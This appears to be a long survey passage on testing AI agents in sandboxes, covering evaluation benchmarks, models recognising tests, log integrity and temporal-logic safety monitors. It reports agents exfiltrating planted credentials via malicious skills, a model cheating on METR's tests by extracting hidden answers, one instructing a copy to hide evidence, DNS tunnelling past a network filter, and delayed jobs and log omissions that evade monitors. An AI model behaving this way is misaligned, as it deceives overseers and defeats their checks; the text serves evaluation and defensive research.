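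The researchers describe disagreements between the two methods as rare, but their disagreement rate counts only runs that the judge rated safe and the script rated unsafe. Many of these involved passwords and other credentials, where the judge missed small but damaging actions. For some models, the judge must have rated runs unsafe that the script rated safe far more often. The judge's unsafe rate for o3-mini is 40 percentage points higher than the script's, so the judge must have flagged at least that share of runs in which the script found no damage. Some of this disagreement is intended, because a failed attempt or an abusive message may leave nothing for the script to detect. Claude Sonnet 4 received the same unsafe rate from both methods, but the methods still disagreed about many individual runs.

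Two human experts also reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs and agreed with each other on 94% of them. They rated 71.7% unsafe, compared with 35.9% for the GPT-4.1 judge. GPT-4.1 also labelled twice as many runs as failures (42.4% against 20.7%), because it treated login problems and error messages as signs that the agent had given up, even when the agent had gone on to the dangerous step. It often missed agents that carried out an unsafe request without explicitly agreeing to it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their unsafe rates as lower bounds. But the experts reviewed only GPT-4o, so the judge's error for the other six models is unknown. If it undercounts unsafe runs more for some models than for others, the models' ranking could be wrong.

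Differences between types of task are also informative. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks with a malicious user but in 85.7% of tasks where everyone meant well. A benchmark with only malicious requests would have made it look like one of the safest models. Web browsing had the highest unsafe rates, between 59% and 75%, but this result is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that long web pages distract the agent from the danger. But tasks that need a browser differ from other tasks in many ways, and no one ran the same task with and without a browser.

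### Planted credentials in OpenSkillRisk

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) used stubs to study skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users download to teach an agent a new procedure. Anyone can publish a skill, and some contain instructions that would harm the user. The researchers collected 175,891 skills from two public marketplaces, filtered them with a scanner and several language models, and selected 263 after human review. Of these, 139 are plainly malicious. The other 124 are dangerous only in some circumstances. For example, one writing skill sends internal documents to an outside service without asking the user for permission.

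In one task, the user asks for configuration files for monitoring a computer system. The skill instructs the agent to also collect login keys, cloud passwords and other secrets and send them out disguised as monitoring data. The sandbox has a home directory containing fake credentials in the right format. The user's request doesn't require these credentials, so the agent has no legitimate reason to open the files that hold them. Stubs replace outside services and log what the agent tries to send.

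This kind of bait gives the researcher a known answer to check against. If a planted key appears in the log of an outgoing request, it must have come from the planted file, and the researcher doesn't have to guess whether the information was secret. A text search could find the key unless the agent had encoded it first. Liu and colleagues instead gave the logs and files to an LLM judge, because they also wanted to know whether the agent had warned the user and finished the legitimate part of the task.

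They tested 15 combinations of model and harness. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 17.11% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 52.85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI. The average was 22.0% for the plainly malicious skills and 35.6% for the others. Agents did worst with skills that quietly changed how they made decisions, for instance by telling them to skip confirmations. In about half of those runs, the agents carried out the unsafe action. The stub logs also helped distinguish what an agent said from what it did. In 8% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the risk to the user but still carried out the risky action.

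The way the researchers prepared the tasks limits what these rates mean. They tried out each task with an agent and revised it if the agent never reached the risky decision or had no safe way to finish. Without this step, a low unsafe rate might have meant only that the tasks didn't work. But the selected tasks bring out the danger, and the prompt usually told the agent to use the skill, so the 17.11% is not the chance that someone who downloads a random skill will be harmed. Each combination attempted each task only once, so the data can't show how much an agent's choice would vary if it repeated a task.

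Stubs also do not show what an action would have led to. Liu and colleagues count an action as unsafe if the agent attempts it or partly carries it out, and they do not claim that real harm would have followed. On a real computer, the stolen key might have expired or a firewall might have blocked the request.

### From a result to a claim

To use any of these results outside the laboratory, a researcher has to argue from what happened in the sandbox to what would happen elsewhere. Singh and colleagues provide a framework for this step. They describe a sandbox as a tuple, *S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*), which for the monitoring task might look like this:

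- *U*, the system under test, is the model together with its harness.
- *E*, the environment, is the project folder, the home directory and the stubs.
- *B*, the boundary, is the container and its network rules.
- *C*, the controllable inputs, includes the skill, the user's request and the planted credentials.
- *M*, the measurement layer, records the agent's calls and the files it produces.
- *I*, the interventions, includes diverting a dangerous call to a stub or stopping the run.
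- *A*, the evidence, is the set of saved logs, files and software versions.
- *R*, the residual risk, includes any dangerous call for which no one wrote a stub.

A claim based on a sandbox test combines a property *P*, which the system satisfied in the scenarios the researcher ran, with a conclusion *D* about deployment that the researcher wants to draw from it. *P* supports *D* only to the extent that certain assumptions hold. These concern how faithful the environment was, which situations it covered, what the monitors could observe, whether the sandbox contained the harm, whether the findings transfer to the real setting, and who reviews the evidence.

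Singh and colleagues break this down into fifteen dimensions. Five concern the experiment's basic quality: fidelity to the world, control over the scenarios, observability, containment and reproducibility. Seven concern realism and integration: moving scenarios between tools, timing, networks, physical machinery, integration with production hardware and software, evidence that results transfer to reality, and the ability to inject attacks and faults. The last three are scale, openness to audit and governance records. Several of the fifteen were devised for robots and vehicles and don't matter for an agent that only handles files.

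A reviewer grades each dimension as strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear, always in relation to a particular claim. Let Rel(*D*) be the dimensions that claim *D* cannot do without, and let *e*(*d*) be the grade of dimension *d*. The support for the claim is then at most

*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over all *d* in Rel(*D*).

In words, a claim is no stronger than its weakest necessary support. An unclear grade counts as absent.

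One example of a tool-using agent draws on WebArena, a benchmark of locally hosted websites, and ToolSandbox, a benchmark of simulated tools that keep their state between calls. Suppose an agent completes most of the tasks, and someone concludes that it is safe to give it access to real accounts. With fixed software versions and complete traces, observability and reproducibility may both be strong. If the experiment left out planted instructions and irreversible actions, the evidence on attacks and on transfer to reality is weak. The experiment also does not show that permission checks would contain the agent's authority over a real account. Without evidence of containment, the safety claim is unsupported, and repeating the same experiment would not change that. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the agent completed most of these tasks with the tools and permissions it had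 in the sandbox.

Taking the minimum prevents the common mistake of letting a large number of well-recorded runs make up for something that no one tested. It is also crude, because a claim with one weak dimension gets the same cap as a claim with six. The grades are only an ordering, so they don't give a probability that the agent is safe. Singh and colleagues point out that strong grades on every dimension would not prove a claim either.

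The choice of Rel(*D*) matters more, because a reviewer who leaves out a dimension never has to grade it, which may raise the cap. Singh and colleagues forbid removing a dimension just because its grade is inconvenient, but their rule provides no way to tell when someone has done so. The grades are also matters of judgement, and Singh and colleagues assigned them in their own examples.

### Agents that recognise a test

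A complete and accurate trace can still mislead if the agent behaved differently because it recognised a test. Singh and colleagues list as a threat an agent that knows its task and hides unsafe behaviour, but none of their fifteen dimensions specifically covers this. It fits best under evidence of transfer. A reviewer might grade transfer as moderate because the sandbox used the same software as a real office, even though the agent had worked out from the invented names that the office wasn't real. The weakest-link rule would then set the cap too high.

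*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, some of ordinary chats and some of agents at work. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination would give 1.

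The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model had the top score. The models were still far from perfect, partly because they also mistook real conversations for tests. In a separate experiment with six models and two questions, about half of the answers about real coding sessions indicated a test. A researcher therefore can't conclude much from an agent's remark that "this might be a test" without knowing how often the agent says the same thing to real users.

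Two features of the method can distort such measurements. First, every model that read the transcripts found those by Claude more like real use than those by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores on real sessions, when ideally it would account for none. Second, questions that work well for one model may work badly for another, lowering the measured AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues choose questions separately for each model and partly correct for the transcripts' origin.

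They regard their results as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which no one has tested. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a third approach, which is to train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones. The classifiers achieved an AUROC above 0.7 for all six models the paper covers. This approach requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

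There is evidence that some models both recognise tests and behave differently as a result. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed the model's safety-related behaviour. A model may behave well because it expects to be watched, or badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation matters. Claude Mythos 5 did the latter in the incidents described in the previous section, when it persuaded itself that a real system was simulated. The rate of unsafe behaviour measured in a recognisable test could therefore be too low or too high, so a researcher can't correct it by adding a safety margin in one direction.

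According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Agents that exploit the scorer

An agent can also get a good score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its suite of software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected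 cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

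Counting a cheating run as a failure gives the model no credit for a task it might have been able to solve honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding cheating runs removes all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

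Estimates of long time horizons would be uncertain even without cheating. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. A few disputed runs can therefore change the estimate substantially.

Scorer exploitation poses a harder problem for the weakest-link rule than test recognition does, because it affects the narrow claim as well as the broad one. In the example of the tool-using agent, the narrow claim was that the agent completed its tasks inside the sandbox, which is also false if the agent read the answers instead. Singh and colleagues define false assurance as a case where a corrupted record raises the apparent grade of the weakest necessary dimension, and with it the cap. But the rule takes the grades as given, so someone has to find the cheating before the minimum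 grade is meaningful.

Safety tests can fail in the same way. If an agent learns that a script checks only whether a protected file still exists, it could empty the file without deleting it. OpenAgentSafety reports that a reliable script often took several rounds of revision because agents kept finding unsafe routes that the first version had missed. This is a less deliberate form of the same problem, since the script measures something narrower than its author intended.

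### Realism checks, trace review and narrower claims

Researchers can respond to test recognition by making the test harder to recognise. Liu and colleagues checked whether a real user could plausibly ask for each OpenSkillRisk task, and put ordinary settings and cache files in the home directory alongside the bait. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how recognisable a benchmark is and publishing that score with the safety results. Researchers can also vary one feature of the environment at a time. *Propensity Inference* (2026) does this with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, relating features such as the amount of background detail and the presence of oversight to the odds that a model mentions being tested.

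However, how realistic a test appears depends partly on which model is judging it. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, GPT-5.4's judgments of transcripts more often depended on how realistic the underlying task was, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more often decided by explicit signs of an evaluation. A test that seems realistic to one model may therefore still be obvious to another. The comparison with real use is also imperfect, because Li and colleagues had to rely on publicly available conversations, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

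Trace review addresses both threats. A reviewer can look for signs that the agent suspected a test and for steps that produced a score without solving the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a rubric for test awareness, which an LLM judge uses to rate transcripts from 1 to 7. Hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about being in a sandbox both count as signs. Researchers can use such ratings to compare the unsafe rate in runs with and without these signs. The comparison is only suggestive, since the tasks that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways.

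A reviewer's findings depend on what the model writes down and what its developer discloses. *Propensity Inference* had to limit its analysis of test awareness to models whose reasoning was consistently available, because some companies provide only summaries of the reasoning or none of it. According to research that Li and colleagues cite, models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests in under 1% of runs, but this isn't evidence that they are unaware of being tested.

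METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and saw the model reason extensively about the evaluation environment. It found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more serious problems. METR partly credits this openness to OpenAI's policy of not training the model to change its written reasoning, since such training could teach it to conceal its intentions. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported an incident in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. A trace with no signs of misbehaviour may therefore come from a model that behaves well or from one that hides its misbehaviour, and METR doubts that tests before release can distinguish the two without deep access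 to the developer's internal systems.

For benchmarks that agents or their developers can learn to game, Singh and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks private, replacing tasks regularly and having someone else repeat the test. They acknowledge that they cannot remove the conflict between keeping tasks private and making them easy for other researchers to check. New tasks would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from extracting an answer in the environment. To address that problem, the researcher has to put the answer where the agent can't reach it or find the extraction in the trace.

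The remaining option is to make narrower claims. METR published all three time horizons and explained how it obtained each, so readers can see that the 11.3-hour figure depends on a convention about how to treat cheating. OpenAgentSafety's results support the claim that the scripts found damage in 32% to 52% of the runs that reached a dangerous point, depending on the model. OpenSkillRisk's results support the claim that agents attempted the unsafe action in at least 17% of tasks chosen to elicit it.

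Such claims are of limited use to someone deciding whether to release a model. METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. It concluded that the model could not, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities rather than on its own measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

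## What has to be recorded about a run

A monitor, a scoring script or a human reviewer can judge a run only from what the experiment recorded. Suppose an agent writes and runs a script, cleanup.py, that deletes b.txt. The experimenter could look for evidence in the model's messages, the tool calls, the operating system's events, the network traffic or the final contents of the disk. The deletion itself would appear only in the operating system's events and as a file missing from the disk.

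### Five places to observe a run

| Observation point | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model messages | The request, the model's replies and any reasoning the provider discloses | Whether the model's statements are true |
| Tool calls and results | Which tool the agent used, with what arguments, and what came back | What a program does once a call has started it |
| Operating-system events | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | The request that led to them |
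| Network traffic | Which servers the agent contacted | Anything that stays inside the sandbox, and usually the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Final state | The files and databases that the run left behind | The order of the steps, and effects outside the sandbox |

Agent frameworks usually log messages and tool calls. For cleanup.py, such a log contains the command that started the script and probably the script's text, so a reviewer can work out what the script should do but not what it did. Monitoring software in the operating system can record the deletion but has no access to the user's request. As Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight*, an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same at the operating system level as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one.

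The AgentSight software records both levels from outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small observation programs inside the kernel, to copy the model's messages before encryption and after decryption. It also records what the agent's process and its child processes do. It links a system event to a model reply if the event came from one of those processes, followed the reply within a fraction of a second, or involved a file name or command that appeared in the reply. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model recognised the attack from those 37. Recording slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

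These links fail when the effect comes much later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs an hourly job and exits. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler starts the job, which connects to an attacker's computer. The framework's log contains the installation but not the connection. AgentSight can't link the connection to the installation, because the scheduler isn't a child process of the agent and the delay is too long. AgentLoupe labels every file the agent writes with the corresponding model exchange, and passes the label to any program that later opens or runs the file. This traced the connection back to the right exchange and slowed the agent by at most 8%. But Bao and colleagues tried it on only two attacks and haven't measured how often the labels miss a link or create a false one. In many experiments, the harness would also remove the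 sandbox before the job ran, so researchers could judge only the installation.

A network log helps detect leaks only on the routes it covers. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a September 2026 incident in which an OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The network filter did not cover that route, and a log of web connections alone would have missed it too.

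The final state is the easiest thing to check automatically, but some harmful actions don't change it. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on customer service agents, includes a tool that sends a password-reset link. An agent that sends the link to an attacker may have given away the account without changing the benchmark's database, so TACT-Bench also searches the trace for forbidden calls. Even for ordinary tasks, *τ-bench* checks the agent's messages as well as the database, because correctly answering a customer's question doesn't change the database.

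A researcher who records everything then has to choose which events each monitor needs, which is difficult when there are thousands of them. AgentSight still had 3,153 events from a team of six coding agents after merging related ones.

### From source event to monitor input

AgenticRV, Ferrando's software for connecting monitors to agents, makes this choice explicit. An adapter for each source, such as the agent framework or the connection to outside tools, converts what happens there into canonical events. These all have the form

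*e* = (*ι*, *a*, *k*, *t*, *d*),

where *ι* is the event's identifier, *a* the adapter it came from, *k* the kind of event, *t* the time and *d* the data, such as a tool's arguments and the task they belong to. Only the outer format is standard, so the contents of *d* still depend on the source.

Each monitor then gets its own version of the events. A projection selects the fields the monitor may receive, and an abstraction converts them into the monitor's input format. Either step can discard an event.

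Ferrando's example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, obtains approval, saves a checkpoint, applies a repair and sends a report. One monitor checks that the approval and the checkpoint are recent. At each step it receives a set of true-or-false values, such as whether an approval has just completed, and never the report's text. Another monitor checks where the report is going and whether it contains a secret. It receives the destination and the text, but no history of approvals.

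The abstraction also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. An approval counts only once it has completed, because an unanswered request permits nothing. A repair counts as soon as the agent attempts it, because the monitor has to judge it before it takes effect. If something blocks the repair, the attempt stays in the record but the system hasn't changed, and a log with a single entry for "repair" can't show the difference.

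### When an observation is sufficient

Ferrando gives an exact condition for whether a monitor's input contains enough information. Let *H* be the set of histories that could occur, obs(*τ*) the monitor's input for a history *τ*, and *b*(*τ*) the correct answer under the rule. The observation is sufficient if, for all *τ* and *τ′* in *H*,

obs(*τ*) = obs(*τ′*) implies *b*(*τ*) = *b*(*τ′*).

In words, two runs that look the same to the monitor must deserve the same verdict. This holds exactly when some function *f* gives the correct answer from the monitor's input alone, so that *b*(*τ*) = *f*(obs(*τ*)) for every history in *H*. The proof has two directions:

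- Suppose such an *f* exists. If two histories produce the same input, *f* returns the same answer for both, and since *f* is always correct, both deserve that answer.
- Suppose the condition holds. For each possible input *w*, pick any history *τ* that produces it and define *f*(*w*) = *b*(*τ*). Every other history that produces *w* deserves the same answer, so it doesn't matter which one was picked, and *f* is always correct.

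The proof shows that a correct function exists, but not how to write a monitor that computes it. The condition also depends on *H*. A monitor may need task identifiers if runs can mix tasks, but not if each run contains only one task.

Ferrando demonstrated this with the rule that an agent may report on an incident only after approval for that same incident. The test sequences contained eight attempts to send a report, six of them unsafe. With full input, the two monitors together blocked all six and allowed the two safe reports. Ferrando then removed the incident identifiers from the first monitor's input, and one unsafe report got through, in which the agent had obtained approval for incident A but reported on incident B. Without identifiers, the monitor's input was the same as if both the approval and the report had been for A.

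In another version, Ferrando kept the identifiers but removed the agent framework's events, including the approvals. The monitor then blocked both safe reports because it had no record of their approvals. Missing information can therefore make a monitor too lenient or too strict.

Discarding events can also change the meaning of a rule that counts steps. Ferrando's first monitor requires an approval at most six steps before a repair, counting every attempt and completion as a step. Suppose the agent obtains approval, runs three diagnostics and attempts the repair. The diagnostics take up six steps, so the repair comes seven steps after the approval and breaks the rule. If the log keeps only the diagnostics' completions, the distance falls to four and the same repair is allowed. If someone filters out the diagnostics as irrelevant, it falls to one. A researcher who cares about elapsed time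 should use timestamps instead of step counts.

A rule that depends only on order is less fragile. When Kekatos and colleagues prepared the STAC chains for monitoring, they dropped every call that was neither an approval nor one of five kinds of risky action. This did not harm their approval rule, which accepts an approval from any earlier point in the chain. But only 357 events remained from 483 chains, so at least 126 chains were left empty. The software had not recognised anything in those chains as risky, and a monitor cannot flag anything in an empty log.

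### STAC and R-Judge

Researchers who replay other people's runs can't go back and record more data. They also need to know how the runs were created, since some collections of runs contain histories that no agent produced on its own.

For *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), language models constructed the attacks. One model planned a chain of two to six calls in which only the last was harmful. Another carried out the calls in a test environment and revised those that failed. A third wrote innocent-sounding user messages leading up to the last call. A fourth then had up to three turns to persuade the agent under test to make that call. In one chain, the user asks the agent to compress a patent application, delete the original as a duplicate, and later delete all ZIP files to save space, which destroys the only remaining copy.

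Kekatos and colleagues replayed a constructed history followed by the planned last call, so the tested agent chose at most that last call. This replay can show whether a monitor recognises such a sequence, but not how often an agent would produce one.

Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) built *R-Judge* to test whether language models can recognise unsafe behaviour in an agent's record. Each record contains a user's instruction followed by one or more rounds of the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response. Human annotators labelled every record safe or unsafe. The paper describes 569 records, while Kekatos and colleagues count 571 in the published data, of which 301 are labelled unsafe and 270 safe.

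R-Judge's safe records let researchers measure false alarms, which they can't do with STAC. However, most of the collection comes from earlier benchmarks, including 414 records from InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions. Annotators made some of the safe records by taking unsafe ToolEmu runs and replacing the risky action with a safe one. The records also average only 2.6 rounds, so a monitor has little history to use.

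### The missing approvals

Kekatos and colleagues audited these two collections and the 6,899 AgentDojo runs that used GPT-4o without a defence. They looked for the information that rules about history need:

| Information | AgentDojo (6,899 runs) | STAC (483 chains) | R-Judge (571 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0 | 6 (1.2%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
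| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| Structured record of the system's state | None | None | None |
| Whether an action is reversible | None | None | None |

Testing rules about consent requires a log that records approvals and timestamps. If approvals are missing, a monitor checking that every risky action was approved will flag every risky action, as a simple list of forbidden tools would. If the log omits timestamps, no one can test a rule that consent must be less than a day old. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to try out such rules.

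Better software for finding approvals would not help with AgentDojo, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. An approval is a response to a proposed action, so the user must be able to reply after the agent proposes one. AgentDojo never allows this, and none of its 68 tools prompts for approval.

STAC chains contain 2.61 user messages on average. When the researchers searched these messages for permission-granting language instead of relying on tool names, they found it in 39 chains (8.1%). But it came before the harmful step, where it could have made a difference, in only three chains (0.6%). The attacker also writes the user's messages in STAC, so a recorded "yes" would not show that the file's owner had agreed to anything.

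For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs. In these runs, the simulated customer speaks 7.08 times on average, and the company policy requires the agent to get confirmation before changing an order or booking. The customer gave permission before the change in 1,039 runs (52.5%), always in reply to an agent message with no tool call. The rate was between 46% and 66% for every combination of model and domain.

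The comparison shows that recorded runs can contain approvals, but τ-bench gives the user a turn and instructs the agent to ask for approval, while the attack collections do neither. Adding user turns to AgentDojo without such an instruction might produce few approvals. The count is approximate because it relies on matching words. Agents changed something in 88.7% of the τ-bench runs, so about four in ten of those runs had no detected approval. Some of these agents may have skipped the confirmation, and some customers may have agreed in words that the search missed.

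τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't replace the other collections. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

### Twelve fields

They also propose that every event in a trace should carry twelve fields:

| Field | Example of what it makes checkable |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Whether consent was less than 24 hours old |
| actor | Whether the user or the agent took the action |
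| tool | Whether the agent used a permitted tool |
| action | Whether the call deletes, pays, sends or only reads |
| object | Whether the deleted file is the approved file |
| recipient | Whether a payment goes to a known payee |
| source | Where the payee's account number came from |
| approval_id | Which approval covers this action |
| session_id | Whether a contact was already known before this session |
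| state_before | Whether the system was in a state that permitted the action |
| state_after | What the action changed |
| trust_domain | Whether a value came from a trusted lookup or from text that an attacker could have written |

Existing collections record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and recipient. They lack real timestamps and the approval, session, state and trust fields. To check the rule about approved deletions, a monitor needs at least the action, the object and an approval tied to that object. In chain 395, an event named "confirm_for_deletion" was enough to satisfy a coarser rule. An approval_id would help only if the harness issued it after a real user had agreed.

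Kekatos and colleagues argue that recording these fields adds little overhead because the harness has the information when it makes the call. This is plausible for a timestamp or an approval, but recording the state before and after each command could add a lot of overhead when the agent works with a real file system. The schema has no field for whether a call was attempted, blocked or completed. Comparing the states before and after the call will often show which of these happened, but not for an action like sending a password-reset link, which leaves the local database unchanged. The schema also has no field for whether an action is reversible, even though the audit covered that information.

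### Who can write to the log

A log with all twelve fields can still be wrong if whatever writes it is unreliable. Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that agent logs have a basic weakness because the side that acts also writes the record. A faulty or compromised agent could omit, change or invent actions. In an experiment, the harness usually writes the log outside the sandbox, which protects it from ordinary commands, but an agent that escapes or finds a writable folder on the host may be able to reach the log.

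A common protection is to make changes detectable. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) propose giving each event *eᵢ* a hash

*hᵢ* = *H*(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*),

where *H* is a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so changing an early entry makes every later fingerprint wrong. However, someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the fingerprints after it. To prevent this, the researcher has to store a recent fingerprint where that person can't change it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and describes later systems in which independent witnesses sign each checkpoint of a log. The witnesses also make it harder for the log's operator to show different versions to different people.

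None of this reveals an event that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain that the harness kept of its own activity flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The harness can leave a deletion out of the log and calculate correct fingerprints for the remaining events. The resulting log is identical to that of a run without the deletion, so by Ferrando's condition no monitor could distinguish the two runs.

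This makes it easier to prove that an agent broke a rule than that it didn't. One authentic record of a deletion, together with a complete list of approvals, can prove a violation. To prove there was no violation, the researcher needs a log that would have recorded any deletion.

Ghosh's Tracekit Box is designed to provide such a log for everything that leaves a sandbox. Each agent works in a microVM with no network card. The agent's connections and the file changes it hands back can leave only through software on the host, which sends each one to a separate program for approval and signing. The agent can't reach the signing key. If the system fails to store an essential record, it stops the microVM and tries to add an entry marking the gap. In most cases, a reader can then tell whether nothing happened or the record was lost.

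The log is complete only for events at the boundary between the host and the microVM. If the host starts cleanup.py, the signed record contains that command but not the programs that the script starts inside the microVM. If the agent contacts an allowed website over an encrypted connection that the host doesn't inspect, the record contains the website's name but not what the agent sent.

Figuera proposes that the service receiving each call sign a receipt for it. A bank could then confirm a transfer that the agent's own log omitted. This requires the service to take part, and it can't confirm a local deletion, because no outside service receives that call.

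A signature's value also depends on who could have used the key. In Ghosh's simplest setup, any program running under the same user account as the signing program could forge a record. Giving the signing program its own account limits forgery to that account and the machine's administrator, and a witness on another machine could detect later rewriting. All the signed logs that Ghosh reports came from the simplest setup. That setup may be enough for a researcher who trusts the host and worries only about the agent, but not for an outside reader who also has to trust the researcher.

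## How a safety rule becomes a monitor

A safety rule can be too vague for a program to check even when the log contains every event needed to check it. "Get approval before deleting a file" doesn't specify whether one approval covers every file, how long an approval lasts, or whether the agent may use it twice. Someone must settle these questions first, and different answers can give different verdicts on the same run.

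### Always, eventually and once

Temporal logic settles them with a few operators that refer to other points in the trace:

- **Always**, written □. The formula □*p* is true at a point if *p* is true there and at every later point.
- **Eventually**, written ◇. The formula ◇*p* is true if *p* is true at that point or at some later one.
- **Once in the past**, written ◆. The formula ◆*p* is true if *p* is true at that point or at some earlier one.

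A first attempt at the deletion rule is

□(delete → ◆approve).

In words, whenever the agent deletes something, an approval has already occurred. This is the loose rule from the first section, under which approval for one file permits the deletion of all the others. To tie each approval to a file, the researcher adds a variable *f* and the quantifier ∀, "for every":

□ ∀*f*. (delete(*f*) → ◆approve(*f*)).

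Kekatos and colleagues use the same form for their rule on destructive actions. Variables like *f* make the logic "first-order". To make approvals expire, the researcher attaches a time window to the past operator, as in ◆[0, 24 h] approve(*f*). This formula is true at an event if someone approved *f* at the time of the event or up to 24 hours before it. With such windows, the notation becomes metric first-order temporal logic, the language of the monitor MonPoly.

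### Four events by hand

Consider a run with four events: approve(f1), read(f2), delete(f2), delete(f1). The monitor's list of approved files is a set *A* that starts empty and grows with each approval:

*Aᵢ* = *Aᵢ₋₁* ∪ {*f* : event *i* approves *f*}.

The table shows the set and the verdict after each event.

| Event | Stored approvals | Check | Verdict on the run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve(f1) | {f1} | None | Inconclusive |
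| read(f2) | {f1} | None | Inconclusive |
| delete(f2) | {f1} | f2 is not in the set | Violated |
| delete(f1) | {f1} | f1 is in the set | Violated |

The last deletion is allowed, but the verdict on the run can't change back because no later action can make the deletion of f2 approved. A monitor that reports each violation separately, as MonPoly does, would fire only at the third event, and a monitor for the loose rule would not fire at all.

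With a 24-hour window, the monitor also has to store the time of the latest approval for each file. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on logs they wrote themselves. MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after the user consented and flagged one 48 hours after. It accepted the export again when the user had renewed consent 10 hours earlier. The action was the same each time, so a rule that checks only the current call could not have distinguished the three cases. Because the logs were invented, the test shows that the notation can express the rule but not how often real agents break it.

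The formula still allows an agent to delete f1, create a new file with the same name and delete that too, all on one approval. To make approvals single-use, the researcher can write

□ ∀*f*. (delete(*f*) → ●(¬delete(*f*) S approve(*f*))),

where ● means "at the previous event", ¬ means "not" and S means "since". A deletion is now allowed only if someone has approved the file and the agent hasn't deleted it since. The monitor implements this by removing f1 from the set after its deletion. The English sentence fits both formulas, so the researcher has to choose.

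Some rules need more than these operators. According to *SoK*, past-time logic with only true-or-false values can't directly express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window, because the monitor would have to count events and divide. Such a rule needs a logic that can compute totals or a language designed for calculations on data streams.

### Verdicts that have to wait

The deletion rule looks backwards, so a monitor can judge each deletion when it happens. Other rules require something of the future. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, give the example that every search must eventually be followed by a citation:

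G(search → F cite).

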